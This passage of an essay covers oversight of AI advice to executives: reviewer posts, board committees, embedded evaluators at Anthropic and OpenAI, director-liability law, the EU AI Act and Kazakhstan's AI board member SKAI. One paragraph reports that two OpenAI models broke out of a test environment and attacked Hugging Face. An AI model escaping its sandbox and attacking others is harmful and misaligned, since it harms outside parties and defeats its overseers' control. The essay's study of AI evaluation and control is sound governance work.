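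The post also needs its own budget for testing. Otherwise the holder has to ask the executive who bought the assistant for money to show that it is unreliable. The budget can be modest. Sixty days of independent analysis, enough for 12 major decisions, would cost £60,000 at £1,000 a day. Another £40,000 might pay for two rounds of tests on the assistants.

For strategic advice, the power to delay a decision seems better than the veto that Candelon and his co-authors want. A veto would make its holder a second decision-maker on takeovers and factories, probably without the experience to judge them. With a power to delay, the holder could stop a decision for five working days, and only a board committee could end or extend the delay. That would give the directors enough time to read the objection, and they would still make the decision.

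Direct access to the board works best as a routine. If the holder meets the committee chair privately every month, nobody can tell from the meetings when the holder has something to report. If they meet only in emergencies, asking for a meeting is in effect accusing a colleague, and the holder may wait too long to ask.

Finally, the executive under review must not be able to dismiss whoever holds the post. Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, lost his job in 2004 after warning that the bank's sales culture was creating too much risk, and he later told Parliament that the warnings were the reason. HBOS denied this, and an inquiry it commissioned from the accounting firm KPMG rejected his claims, but the bank had to be rescued in 2008. European Union banking law now forbids a bank to remove its head of risk without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory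 role. A similar rule for AI oversight should also cover pay, budget and reorganisations, since executives can abolish a post without dismissing anyone.

### Who could hold it

| Holder | Best argument | Conflict of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Knows the systems and who uses them | Succeeds when people use more AI | US federal agencies |
| Chief risk officer | Already challenges executives and reports to the board | Belongs to management and may have helped to shape the plan | UK banks |
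| Separate oversight officer | Has no other target to meet | Depends on executives for information, and may hold a second job | Anthropic |
| Board committee | Can overrule the chief executive | May already have backed the strategy | OpenAI |

None of these examples is a close match. The American officers oversee AI across whole government agencies, the British rules cover almost everything a bank does, and the two AI companies were worried about the dangers of their own models.

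### Chief AI officers

In a 2025 IBM survey of about 2,300 organisations, 26% had a chief AI officer, up from 11% two years earlier. These officers usually know which AI assistants the company has and what the assistants can do, and may have chosen them. If the board judges its chief AI officer by how many employees use AI, evidence that an assistant gives poor strategic advice makes the officer look worse.

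Under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, each US federal agency has a chief AI officer who both promotes AI and manages its risks. A White House fact sheet called these officers "change agents and AI advocates". Agencies had a year to apply minimum practices, such as testing before use and human oversight, to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

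The chief AI officer can waive those practices for a particular system, with written reasons. The person who promotes a system can therefore also exempt it from testing, though the budget office receives a report of the waiver. The high-impact rules probably wouldn't cover an agency head who asks a chatbot how to reorganise the agency.

Evaluations suggest that appointing a senior officer does not quickly produce reliable information. In December 2023, before the appointments became compulsory, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 AI inventories it examined. In January 2025 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security published *DHS Has Taken Steps to Develop and Govern Artificial Intelligence, But More Action Is Needed to Ensure Appropriate Use*. It found that the department had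 no plan for carrying out its AI strategy and no sound process for checking its records of AI use, although it had appointed a chief AI officer, who was also its chief information officer, in 2023.

This evidence does not compare agencies before and after the post was created, so they might have done worse without it. But an officer who cannot find all of an agency's approved AI systems will have even more trouble finding its leaders' private chatbot conversations.

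### Risk officers and personal responsibility

A chief risk officer has more practice at telling executives what they do not want to hear. But the officer usually sits on the executive committee, and may have spent months helping to make a takeover acceptable before anyone asks for an independent view of it.

British banking regulators try to stop executives from blaming failures on a committee or each other. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in 2016, regulators approve the people who hold the most senior posts, including the chief risk officer. Each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one person's area, regulators can punish that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

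The case of Carlos Abarca is the most relevant to AI advice. He was chief information officer of the British bank TSB when it moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, and many could not reach their accounts afterwards. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 after finding that he had not made sure TSB obtained enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. The supplier had sent a written assurance, which he should have tested. An executive who accepts an AI supplier's claims about its model's accuracy without testing them is making a similar mistake.

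In the regulator's 2020 evaluation of the regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought it had improved individual behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this, and the evaluation could not compare them with similar banks outside the regime. Regulators have fined very few people. Some of the benefit may come from writing down who is responsible for what, which an ordinary company can do without a law.

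British regulators have not settled what a manager must do under the regime when their bank uses AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, explain this by the end of the year. The committee was concerned with harm to customers rather than AI advice to the managers themselves.

### A separate oversight officer

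An officer whose only job is to review AI advice has no AI adoption target to meet and no part in the plan. But companies tend to give the post to someone already busy with other work.

Anthropic created a Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure it followed its own policy on catastrophic risk. Under the October 2024 version, the officer and the chief executive both had to approve decisions to train or release models. The officer also received reports of breaches and had to tell the board promptly about serious ones. As written, the role is close to the post described above.

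Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Both understood the models as well as anyone could, and a founder is hard to intimidate. But the person who checked a model's release also had a leading role in building it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that outside evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, which a co-founder would be unlikely to meet.

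The evidence on how the post worked comes mostly from Anthropic. In October 2024 the company published a review of the policy's first year, in which it admitted some breaches, including finishing a set of evaluations three days late. Reporting such small failures suggests that the company was at least looking for them. There seems to be no outside evaluation of whether the officer ever stopped something the chief executive wanted.

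In most companies, a retired finance director or risk officer could do the job in two days a week. They would have a contract from the board committee and no prospect of promotion by the chief executive. They would know less about the business than an insider and would need one to explain it.

### Board committees

Only the board can tell a chief executive to stop, so any of the other three reviewers eventually needs its support. But the board depends on management for its information. The directors may also have approved the strategy a year earlier, in which case they will not welcome a finding that it rested on a faulty AI recommendation.

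The accounting firm EY reviewed disclosures by Fortune 100 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, and found that 40% had assigned AI oversight to at least one board committee in 2025, up from 11% in 2024. The audit committee was the most common choice. The share is probably higher in 2026, given that rate of change, but a committee with AI in its charter may do no more than hear an annual presentation on it. WilmerHale's *Board Oversight And Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites surveys in which only a minority of boards had formal frameworks or clear measures for overseeing AI.

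The audit committee has the advantage of already working with internal audit, but it has a lot of other work, and its members are usually chosen for their knowledge of accounts. A separate technology committee would know more about AI but might consider a takeover outside its remit. The committee that already hears from the chief risk officer is probably the best one to review AI advice on strategy.

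OpenAI has one of the few board committees with a stated power to delay. Its Safety and Security Committee can hold back a new model until the company has dealt with the committee's safety concerns. In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent of management, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it. There appears to be no public record of how often the committee has held back a model.

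Power over launches can also come too late, because a model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. One of the two was not available to the public. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had failed to secure and monitor its tests. OpenAI replied that every major AI company faces the same challenge. The allegations are unproven, and none that CBS News reports concerns the committee. A board that reviews a strategy only when the final paper arrives may also be too late, because executives may already have acted, for instance by locking a studio out of its publishing account.

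No single person or body has all the knowledge, time and authority needed. It would probably work best for a board committee to have the power to delay decisions, and for the chief risk officer or a part-time oversight officer to review the AI's advice on the committee's behalf. The chief AI officer can supply the logs and run the tests, but someone else should write the test cases and report the scores.

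### The White House accord

Companies can also bring in outsiders. Much of the recent experience with this comes from AI developers, and it covers how they build and test their models, not the advice executives get from those models.

President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page document, which Trump called "self-policing". The signatories promised four layers of control. Technical controls monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks, an internal team checks that those controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives reports from both the internal team and the external reviewer, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

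According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, although they will meet to develop standards. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the dates officials set when they met the companies again on 3 December.

| Layer | Position in early December 2026 | Equivalent for AI advice to executives |
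|---|---|---|
| Controls inside the company | Minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 | Accounts that keep every conversation, and tiers for decisions |
| Internal team | Due by 31 December 2026 | A reviewer with power to delay |
| External auditor | Due by 31 December 2026 | An outside test of the reviews each year |
| Board committee | Companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 | A committee that decides whether a delay stands |

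The right-hand column is only an analogy, and the signatories have not promised to do what it describes. Even if all six companies meet the dates, a retailer that asks ChatGPT a bad question about whether to buy a rival will be no better protected than before.

State laws on outside assessment, including those of Illinois and California, are also aimed at AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside assessors. The act does not require an audit, and it places no duties on companies that only take a model's advice.

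### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. The companies and their evaluators then had to negotiate what such access means, which should interest any board that plans to hire an outside auditor.

Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards for evaluators' access or reporting and no settled way of funding them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group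 of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

The non-profit METR got better terms from Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices and computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings, and METR can object publicly to a redaction. Newer partners have weaker terms; the biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, needs approval before it publishes.

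These terms were hard to get. People who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

Redaction can make an assessment harder to check even when the evaluators reach their own conclusions. The headline result of a separate METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish, who accepted that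 the redactions had this effect but defended them because the details could help other developers go faster.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, under which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would each examine a different question. Apollo has six people there for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a visit of only six weeks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the main readers of Goodfire's work will be OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an auditor.

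Critics say this falls short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) also reports that OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

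Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly meets the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. That seems a fair reading, and it shows how little the accord requires.

### Hiring an outside auditor for executive advice

An outside auditor could do the same annual audit of AI-assisted decisions as the internal audit team, and would notice things that insiders no longer see. But executives could easily arrange a lenient audit. Several of the terms that evaluators have fought for would help prevent this.

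The board committee should choose and pay the auditor. US law has required this for the auditors of listed companies' accounts since 2002. The auditor should do no other significant work for the company and should choose which decisions to examine without help from the executives who made them. It also needs to speak to staff in private.

The auditor's report should state what the company would not let the auditor see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to disclose such gaps "meta-transparency". This right matters less for public readers here, since no company will publish its takeover plans. The committee needs to know what was withheld because it can order the executives to hand it over.

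Outsiders who want to be invited back may also soften their conclusions. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack together. They planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report. A fixed three-year contract that executives cannot end early would reduce that pressure on a company's auditor.

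### Responsibility, formality and delay

Appointing an oversight officer could make everyone else less careful. The executive may assume that the officer has checked the advice, while the officer assumes that the executive would not have signed something foolish. The British regime suggests writing down two separate responsibilities, so that the decision owner answers for the decision and the oversight officer answers only for whether the review took place and its findings reached the board. If a takeover fails, the board can then question each of them about their own responsibility. Anthropic similarly insists that its evaluators make its accountability easier to verify and do not reduce it.

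Directors may still read less closely once a senior officer has signed, so the signed note should list what the officer did not check.

The post could also become a formality. In 2019 Google set up an eight-member council of outsiders to advise on AI and dissolved it about a week later. Its members were to meet four times a year without pay, and it was unclear which projects they would see or who would act on their advice. Candelon and his co-authors blame this design for the council's failure, but the immediate cause was a protest over the membership, particularly the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against her appointment. Stronger powers would not have saved the council, because it had lost the staff's confidence before it could use them.

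An article from the business school IMD argues more generally that it is not enough for leaders to approve AI principles, appoint ethics committees and add a slide on AI risk to the board's agenda. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, itself an outside evaluator, similarly warns that outside evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on actual decisions.

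Each year the oversight officer should report to the board how many decisions he or she reviewed, delayed and changed, and how often someone overruled the officer's objections. As with any reviewer, a long run of approvals without a single change is a warning sign.

The strongest objection is about speed. A&O Shearman warns that moving too slowly is one of the biggest risks for companies and that heavy governance can paralyse them. It also argues that good governance speeds up adoption, citing a KPMG survey of more than 2,100 senior leaders. Only 11% said they were turning AI into measurable results at scale, and over 80% of those had governance in place to manage the risk. But successful companies may have more money to spend on governance, and the 80% figure means little without the equivalent for the other 89%. Candelon and his co-authors claim that a stronger review board is less likely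 to become a bottleneck, but they offer no evidence.

The delay depends mainly on how many decisions go to review. If only the 12 major ones did, about a quarter of them would arrive while a single reviewer was busy with another. If the company also sent 300 routine decisions for a one-day review, the reviewer would have 360 days of work in total, far more than one person can do in a year, and the backlog would grow for as long as the rule lasted.

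Dinsmore's *Practical AI Oversight for Business Leaders* recommends building oversight in stages. A company first puts AI on the audit agenda, then forms a team to vet its tools, and adds independent testing and board reporting once AI is a core business function. The early steps are cheap and sensible, but strategic advice needs independent testing and board reporting even when the company uses little AI. A family firm that asks a chatbot only one question all year still needs someone to check the answer if the question is whether to sell the business.

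## Who is legally answerable for a decision based on AI advice

Directors of a company with outside shareholders make decisions with other people's money, so the law lets those shareholders ask whether the directors did their job. By contrast, an owner who sells a family firm on a chatbot's advice risks only the family's money.

If the advice turns out badly, outsiders usually sue the company first, as the studio's sellers did with Krafton. The judgment in that case enforced a contract and did not decide whether Krafton's chief executive had failed in his duties to Krafton. That would take a separate claim, brought by the company or by shareholders on its behalf, to recover the loss from the people responsible. In such claims, courts mainly consider whether the directors were adequately informed when they decided and whether they monitored serious risks. Delaware, where about two-thirds of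 America's 500 largest companies are incorporated, has the most detailed law on both questions.

### Whether the directors were informed

Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and without a conflict of interest. Unless a shareholder disproves one of these, the court will not ask whether the decision was wise. To show that directors were uninformed, the shareholder has to prove gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake.

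The directors of Trans Union, which leased railway wagons, failed this test in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). They agreed to sell the company for $55 a share after a meeting of about two hours. They relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who had suggested the price. Nobody had properly valued the company. The price was well above the market price, but the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent. *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) points out that the court objected to the directors' preparation, not to the decision itself.

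A board could risk liability if it approved a good takeover after reading only a chatbot's five-page summary. It would probably be safe from liability if it had spent three meetings testing an AI valuation, even if the valuation proved wrong.

Few directors now pay damages for carelessness. Since 1986, Delaware law has allowed a company's charter to free directors from paying them, and most large companies have adopted such a clause. Since 2022, a charter can also protect senior executives, but not against claims that shareholders bring on the company's behalf. A chief executive who carelessly follows AI advice therefore has less protection than the directors who approve the plan. These clauses do not cover bad faith or disloyalty, and a court can still block a deal.

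### Relying on an AI system

Section 141(e) of Delaware's company law also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports and opinions from its officers, employees and board committees. They may rely in the same way on "any other person" for matters they reasonably believe are within that person's professional or expert competence, provided the company chose the person with reasonable care. The section protects only directors, so a chief executive cannot use it to defend actions taken as an executive.

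An AI system does not fit this text well. It is not an officer or an employee, and Delaware's general definition of a "person" includes companies and individuals but does not mention software. A board might argue that the person is OpenAI, the company that supplies ChatGPT, but OpenAI gave no opinion on the takeover, and under its terms, users should not treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice.

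The board might also call the saved output a company record. Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, argues that raw output is not naturally a corporate record, because it is produced outside the controls that make such records reliable. It adds that the law lets directors rely on people because directors can question them, and because those people owe duties of their own and have careers at stake. The guide advises directors to test AI output and treat it as one input among several. A court could take a more generous view, but none appears to have applied section 141(e) to AI output yet.

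It is safer for a board to receive AI advice through a human. If a finance director uses an AI assistant to draft a valuation, checks it against the accounts and presents it as her own, the board has a report from an officer, which the section covers. Few people would ask whether the assistant was a "person", since she used it as a tool, like a spreadsheet.

This works only if she did the checking. In *Van Gorkom*, the court refused to treat the chief executive's talk as a report under section 141(e) because he knew too little about the deal. It required "good faith, not blind, reliance". An executive who reads out a chatbot's conclusion without checking it is in much the same position as that chief executive.

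In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a large payment to a departing president of Disney, the Delaware Supreme Court later listed ways to defeat a claim to have relied on an expert. Apart from waste and fraud, they apply fairly easily to AI-assisted reports. The examples are hypothetical.

| What a shareholder could show | Example with an AI-assisted report |
|---|---|
| The directors did not in fact rely on the expert | They read a chatbot's summary and never opened the expert's valuation |
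| They did not rely in good faith | They knew that nobody had checked the figures |
| They could not reasonably believe the expert was competent on the subject | An IT manager vouched for the price of a takeover |
| The company chose the expert carelessly, and the directors were to blame | They hired the cheapest consultant without asking who would do the analysis |
| The problem was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent | The valuation left out all the target's debts |

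A human adviser also gives shareholders someone else to sue. In *Rural/Metro*, the Delaware court made the investment bank RBC Capital pay about $76 million for helping a board breach its duties in a sale. A bank that signs an AI-drafted valuation takes on some of that risk. An AI supplier normally limits its liability by contract, and a shareholder would struggle to show that the supplier knowingly took part in a breach.

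### Whether directors must use AI

Helleringer and Möslein think the duty to be informed could eventually require directors to use AI, an expected duty they call the AI judgment rule. They argue that the law protects only directors who inform themselves, and that AI can analyse far more data than people can. As the tools become cheaper and more accurate, directors will find it harder to justify ignoring them. German law supports this view, because it requires directors to decide on the basis of "appropriate information". Helleringer and Möslein also suggest that courts might one day expect boards to use AI to counter their own biases.

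Their main business example is Coca-Cola, which reported a 189% increase in sales from marketing decisions based on data and AI. This is weak support for a duty on boards, because a drinks company can learn from millions of purchases, whereas a board may consider one large takeover in five years.

Helleringer and Möslein acknowledge that predictions help when the past resembles the current decision, but not in an unprecedented political crisis. They note that even in hiring executives, about 70% of the variation in later performance remains unexplained. They also cite a 1989 Delaware ruling that how much information to gather is itself a business judgement. Under their rule, a retailer with ten years of sales data might need a good reason to close 50 shops without using a forecasting tool, but a board responding to the sudden outbreak of a war would not.

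The experiments on bias weaken the case further, because a court would struggle to call a board uninformed for refusing a tool whose recommendation changed with the order of the options.

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, worry more about boards that do use AI. They argue that courts leave business decisions alone because directors have exercised their own judgement, and that this reason weakens if a system the directors do not understand has in effect made the choice. They also fear that procedure could replace judgement. A board might have an AI policy, signed approvals and a complete audit trail even though no director ever questioned a recommendation.

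This is a real danger, but their answer involves more procedure. They want boards to record their deliberations, have a process for strange outputs, and document any disagreement with an AI recommendation. A board could do all this without thinking any harder. The records would be better evidence if they included a specific correction, such as the finding that half the depots in a proposed merger had to stay open.

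Directors have long relied on methods they cannot fully follow. Few could rebuild an investment bank's valuation model, yet courts still defer to boards that use one. Unlike an AI system, however, a banker can explain the model and has a reputation to lose.

The two articles disagree less than they seem to, because Montagnani and Passador also expect that failing to use AI could become a breach of duty once it is standard in an industry. Their most practical suggestion is that directors should disclose any influence over, or benefit from, the AI systems that inform a decision. If a director owns shares in a supplier and adjusts the company's ranking tool to favour it, the director still has a conflict of interest, even if the tool appears neutral. This is a problem of loyalty, so the business judgment rule does not protect the director.

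### Whether the directors kept watch

Directors' duty of oversight is often called the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a healthcare company whose employees had paid doctors for referring patients. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, and must then monitor it. A shareholder who sues has to show that the directors utterly failed to set up such a system or consciously ignored its reports, not just that they were careless. The judge in *Caremark* called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

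Courts do let some claims against directors proceed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it.

Two cases about the aircraft maker Boeing show what difference a reporting system makes. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, shareholders alleged that the board had no proper system for monitoring safety. Morgan Zurn, then a Delaware vice chancellor, let the main claim proceed in 2021, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it.

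In January 2024 a panel called a door plug came off a Boeing aircraft during an Alaska Airlines flight. Shareholders sued again, alleging that the board had ignored warnings about manufacturing and approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. Zurn, by then a justice of the state's supreme court, heard this case too and dismissed it on 13 August 2026.

Boeing's own lawyers describe the ruling in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* (Nelles, Traps and colleagues, 2026). By their account, the shareholders' own complaint and the records the shareholders had obtained described detailed reports to the board on safety and manufacturing, and management's responses to them. The shareholders argued that the many reports were a warning sign, but Zurn agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". She also held that reports about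 risks under investigation may show that a system is working.

The lawyers naturally emphasise how much protection the ruling gives directors. The court was deciding whether the case could continue, so nobody tested the evidence at trial. Shareholders who sue on a company's behalf usually have to show first that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue, for instance because most directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. The Boeing shareholders failed to show this.

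A bad AI recommendation would rarely support an oversight claim. If a company overpays for a rival because a model misread a contract, that is a business loss, which Delaware courts distinguish from a breach of the law. In 2009 they dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors should have foreseen the bank's losses on risky mortgages.

The claim would be stronger if directors used AI to monitor the company. For example, an airline's board might read AI summaries of its safety reports, and an engineer might show the directors that the tool had omitted serious defects on three occasions. If they kept reading only the summaries, a shareholder could argue that they consciously ignored a known gap. Goodwin also treats a tool that selects information for directors as part of the board's reporting system, and recommends approved tools, defined controls and periodic review. No Delaware court seems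 to have decided an oversight claim about AI advice.

In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Delaware court held that executives also have a duty of oversight, though usually only within their own area. An AI oversight officer could therefore face a claim for deliberately keeping quiet after learning that the chief executive was using a chatbot to plan something illegal.

### The United Kingdom and South Africa

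Britain has no statutory business judgment rule and no equivalent of section 141(e), though its courts are also reluctant to second-guess honest commercial decisions. Section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in their role, and it raises the standard for those with special knowledge. An accountant on the board who accepted an AI's misreading of a balance sheet would therefore be held to a higher standard than a colleague from marketing.

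Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgement. They may take advice, but a director who always voted as an AI system recommended would struggle to show any such judgement. Under section 172, directors must also have regard to matters such as employees, the environment and the long term. Montagnani and Passador argue that directors could breach their duties by relying on a system that considers only shareholders' returns and filters out the rest.

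In *Re Barings (No 5)* (1999), decided after the trader Nick Leeson caused the collapse of Barings Bank, a British court held that directors may delegate to other people but must still supervise them, and must know enough about the business to do so. The court was deciding whether to ban directors from managing companies, which it can do even if nobody wins damages. The same reasoning probably applies to delegating to an AI assistant, but no reported British case appears to have tested this.

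South Africa's Companies Act is closer to Delaware's law. It protects directors who took reasonably diligent steps to become informed, had no undisclosed personal financial interest and had a rational basis for the decision. As in Delaware, the sources it lets directors rely on are people: competent employees, professionals the company has retained and board committees.

King V is South Africa's corporate governance code, published by the Institute of Directors in South Africa in October 2025 for financial years starting from January 2026. Under the code, the board is responsible for governing technology, including AI, and people should remain accountable for its use. The code is voluntary for most organisations, which explain in a standard template how they have applied it. South African courts have referred to earlier King codes when judging directors' conduct, so a claimant could cite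 King V against a board that ignored it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use and does not set duties for directors. A system that advises a board on strategy is not normally high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is listed in Annex III. The list includes hiring and managing workers, deciding whether individuals can borrow, and running critical infrastructure, but not takeovers, investment or corporate strategy. Montagnani and Passador mention strategic risk management alongside employment and credit when they discuss high-risk systems, but Annex III does not list it.

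Whether the high-risk rules apply to an AI assistant doesn't depend on the size of the decision. The rules cover an assistant that screens applicants for a warehouse job but may not cover one that recommends a €10 billion merger.

A board can bring its assistant into the Act's high-risk category by changing what it uses the assistant for. Advice on whether to close a factory is probably not a listed use. But if directors ask the assistant to rank 30 managers by performance and recommend whom to dismiss, they are using it for a listed employment purpose. The Act exempts some minor and preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile individuals. A company that repurposes a general assistant for a high-risk use may also take on the supplier's duties, which are heavier than a user's.

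Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. From the 2027 date, an employer that uses an Annex III system will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the affected workers.

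For ordinary strategic advice, the Act requires little of the company. Since February 2025, organisations have had to make sure that staff who use AI understand it well enough, though the European Commission proposed softening this duty as part of the amendments. Suppliers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025.

Montagnani and Passador expect the Act to influence courts indirectly, even outside Europe, by showing what careful supervision looks like. Judges may well borrow from it, but a board that does only the minimum the Act requires for strategic advice will have done very little checking.

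### SKAI on the board of Samruk-Kazyna

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has gone further than taking AI advice and appointed an AI system as a director. The fund owns large stakes in the country's railways, energy and mining. In October 2025 it presented the system, SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), to the president as an independent board member with voting rights. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008.

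The prime minister chaired the first meeting with SKAI, where the board reviewed the fund's nine-month results, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). By early January SKAI had taken part in six meetings. The fund's managing director for digitalisation told reporters that each meeting had three to seven items, and that SKAI gave an opinion on each and then voted. Like the other directors, it had voted for almost all of them, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026).

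That makes between 18 and 42 votes, with little sign that SKAI changed any result. The other directors may have brought only sound proposals, or SKAI may have learned from 17 years of approvals what this board normally approves. The fund does not seem to have published the opinions, so outsiders cannot tell which.

The legal objection to having an AI on Samruk-Kazyna's board is that Article 54 of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person to be a director. The fund replied that a special law lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. But Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, observes that the special law does not change who is eligible. In January 2026 the Russian news agency TASS reported that Kazakhstan's financial regulator had taken the same view in a letter to an association of minority shareholders. The regulator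 wrote that the rule applies to every joint-stock company, including state-owned ones, and that an independent director needs professional judgement and personal responsibility.

Ospanov, a lawyer at Unicase, was more concerned about the effect on decisions. The fund's board approves share sales, bond issues and major investments, and in some circumstances a shareholder or a dissenting director can challenge a decision in court. When the board votes by post, somebody has to sign SKAI's ballot, which might break the rule that directors may not delegate their functions. It is also unclear whether SKAI counts towards a quorum. He advised investors to seek written promises of compensation in case a court cancels a decision that SKAI took part in. There seem to be no reports of such a case.

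Records of SKAI's status differ slightly. In March 2026 the state news agency Kazinform reported that the board had six members and named six people. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a stock exchange notice, announced in May that the election of one more person had brought the total to eight. These figures are consistent only if the exchange counted SKAI as a member. The fund's own list, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, still named SKAI as a member in late August but used the title "Independent Director" only for four of the humans.

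The clearest description is in a draft listing document for the fund's railway company. HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* describes SKAI as an "additional member on a pilot basis", and the passage does not mention a vote. This may be an unannounced retreat from the original claim, or just a shorter description.

The pilot could soon change. On 1 December 2026 the president criticised ineffective boards at the fund and its companies, and the fund got a new chief executive. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that the government has a month to prepare reforms, but the article does not mention SKAI.

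Delaware also requires every director to be a natural person. A company that wants an AI system at board meetings can avoid this restriction by giving the system no vote. The Abu Dhabi investment company IHC made an AI called Aiden Insight a board observer, which follows the discussion and offers analysis. The human directors then answer for every decision. The same would be true in practice at Samruk-Kazyna, because nobody could recover a loss from the AI system SKAI.

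### Chats as evidence

American law protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, and separately protects material prepared for litigation. Two federal rulings from February 2026 reached different results on whether either protection covers chats with an AI system. Goodwin describes them as the first rulings on the question.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant used a public AI tool to generate documents about his case without direction from his lawyers. The court held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied, reasoning that the tool was not a lawyer and that the supplier's terms allowed it to share users' data with others. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman representing herself did not have to hand over her AI queries and the answers. The court treated them as material prepared for litigation that reflected her own thinking,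 and held that using the tool did not disclose them to her opponent.

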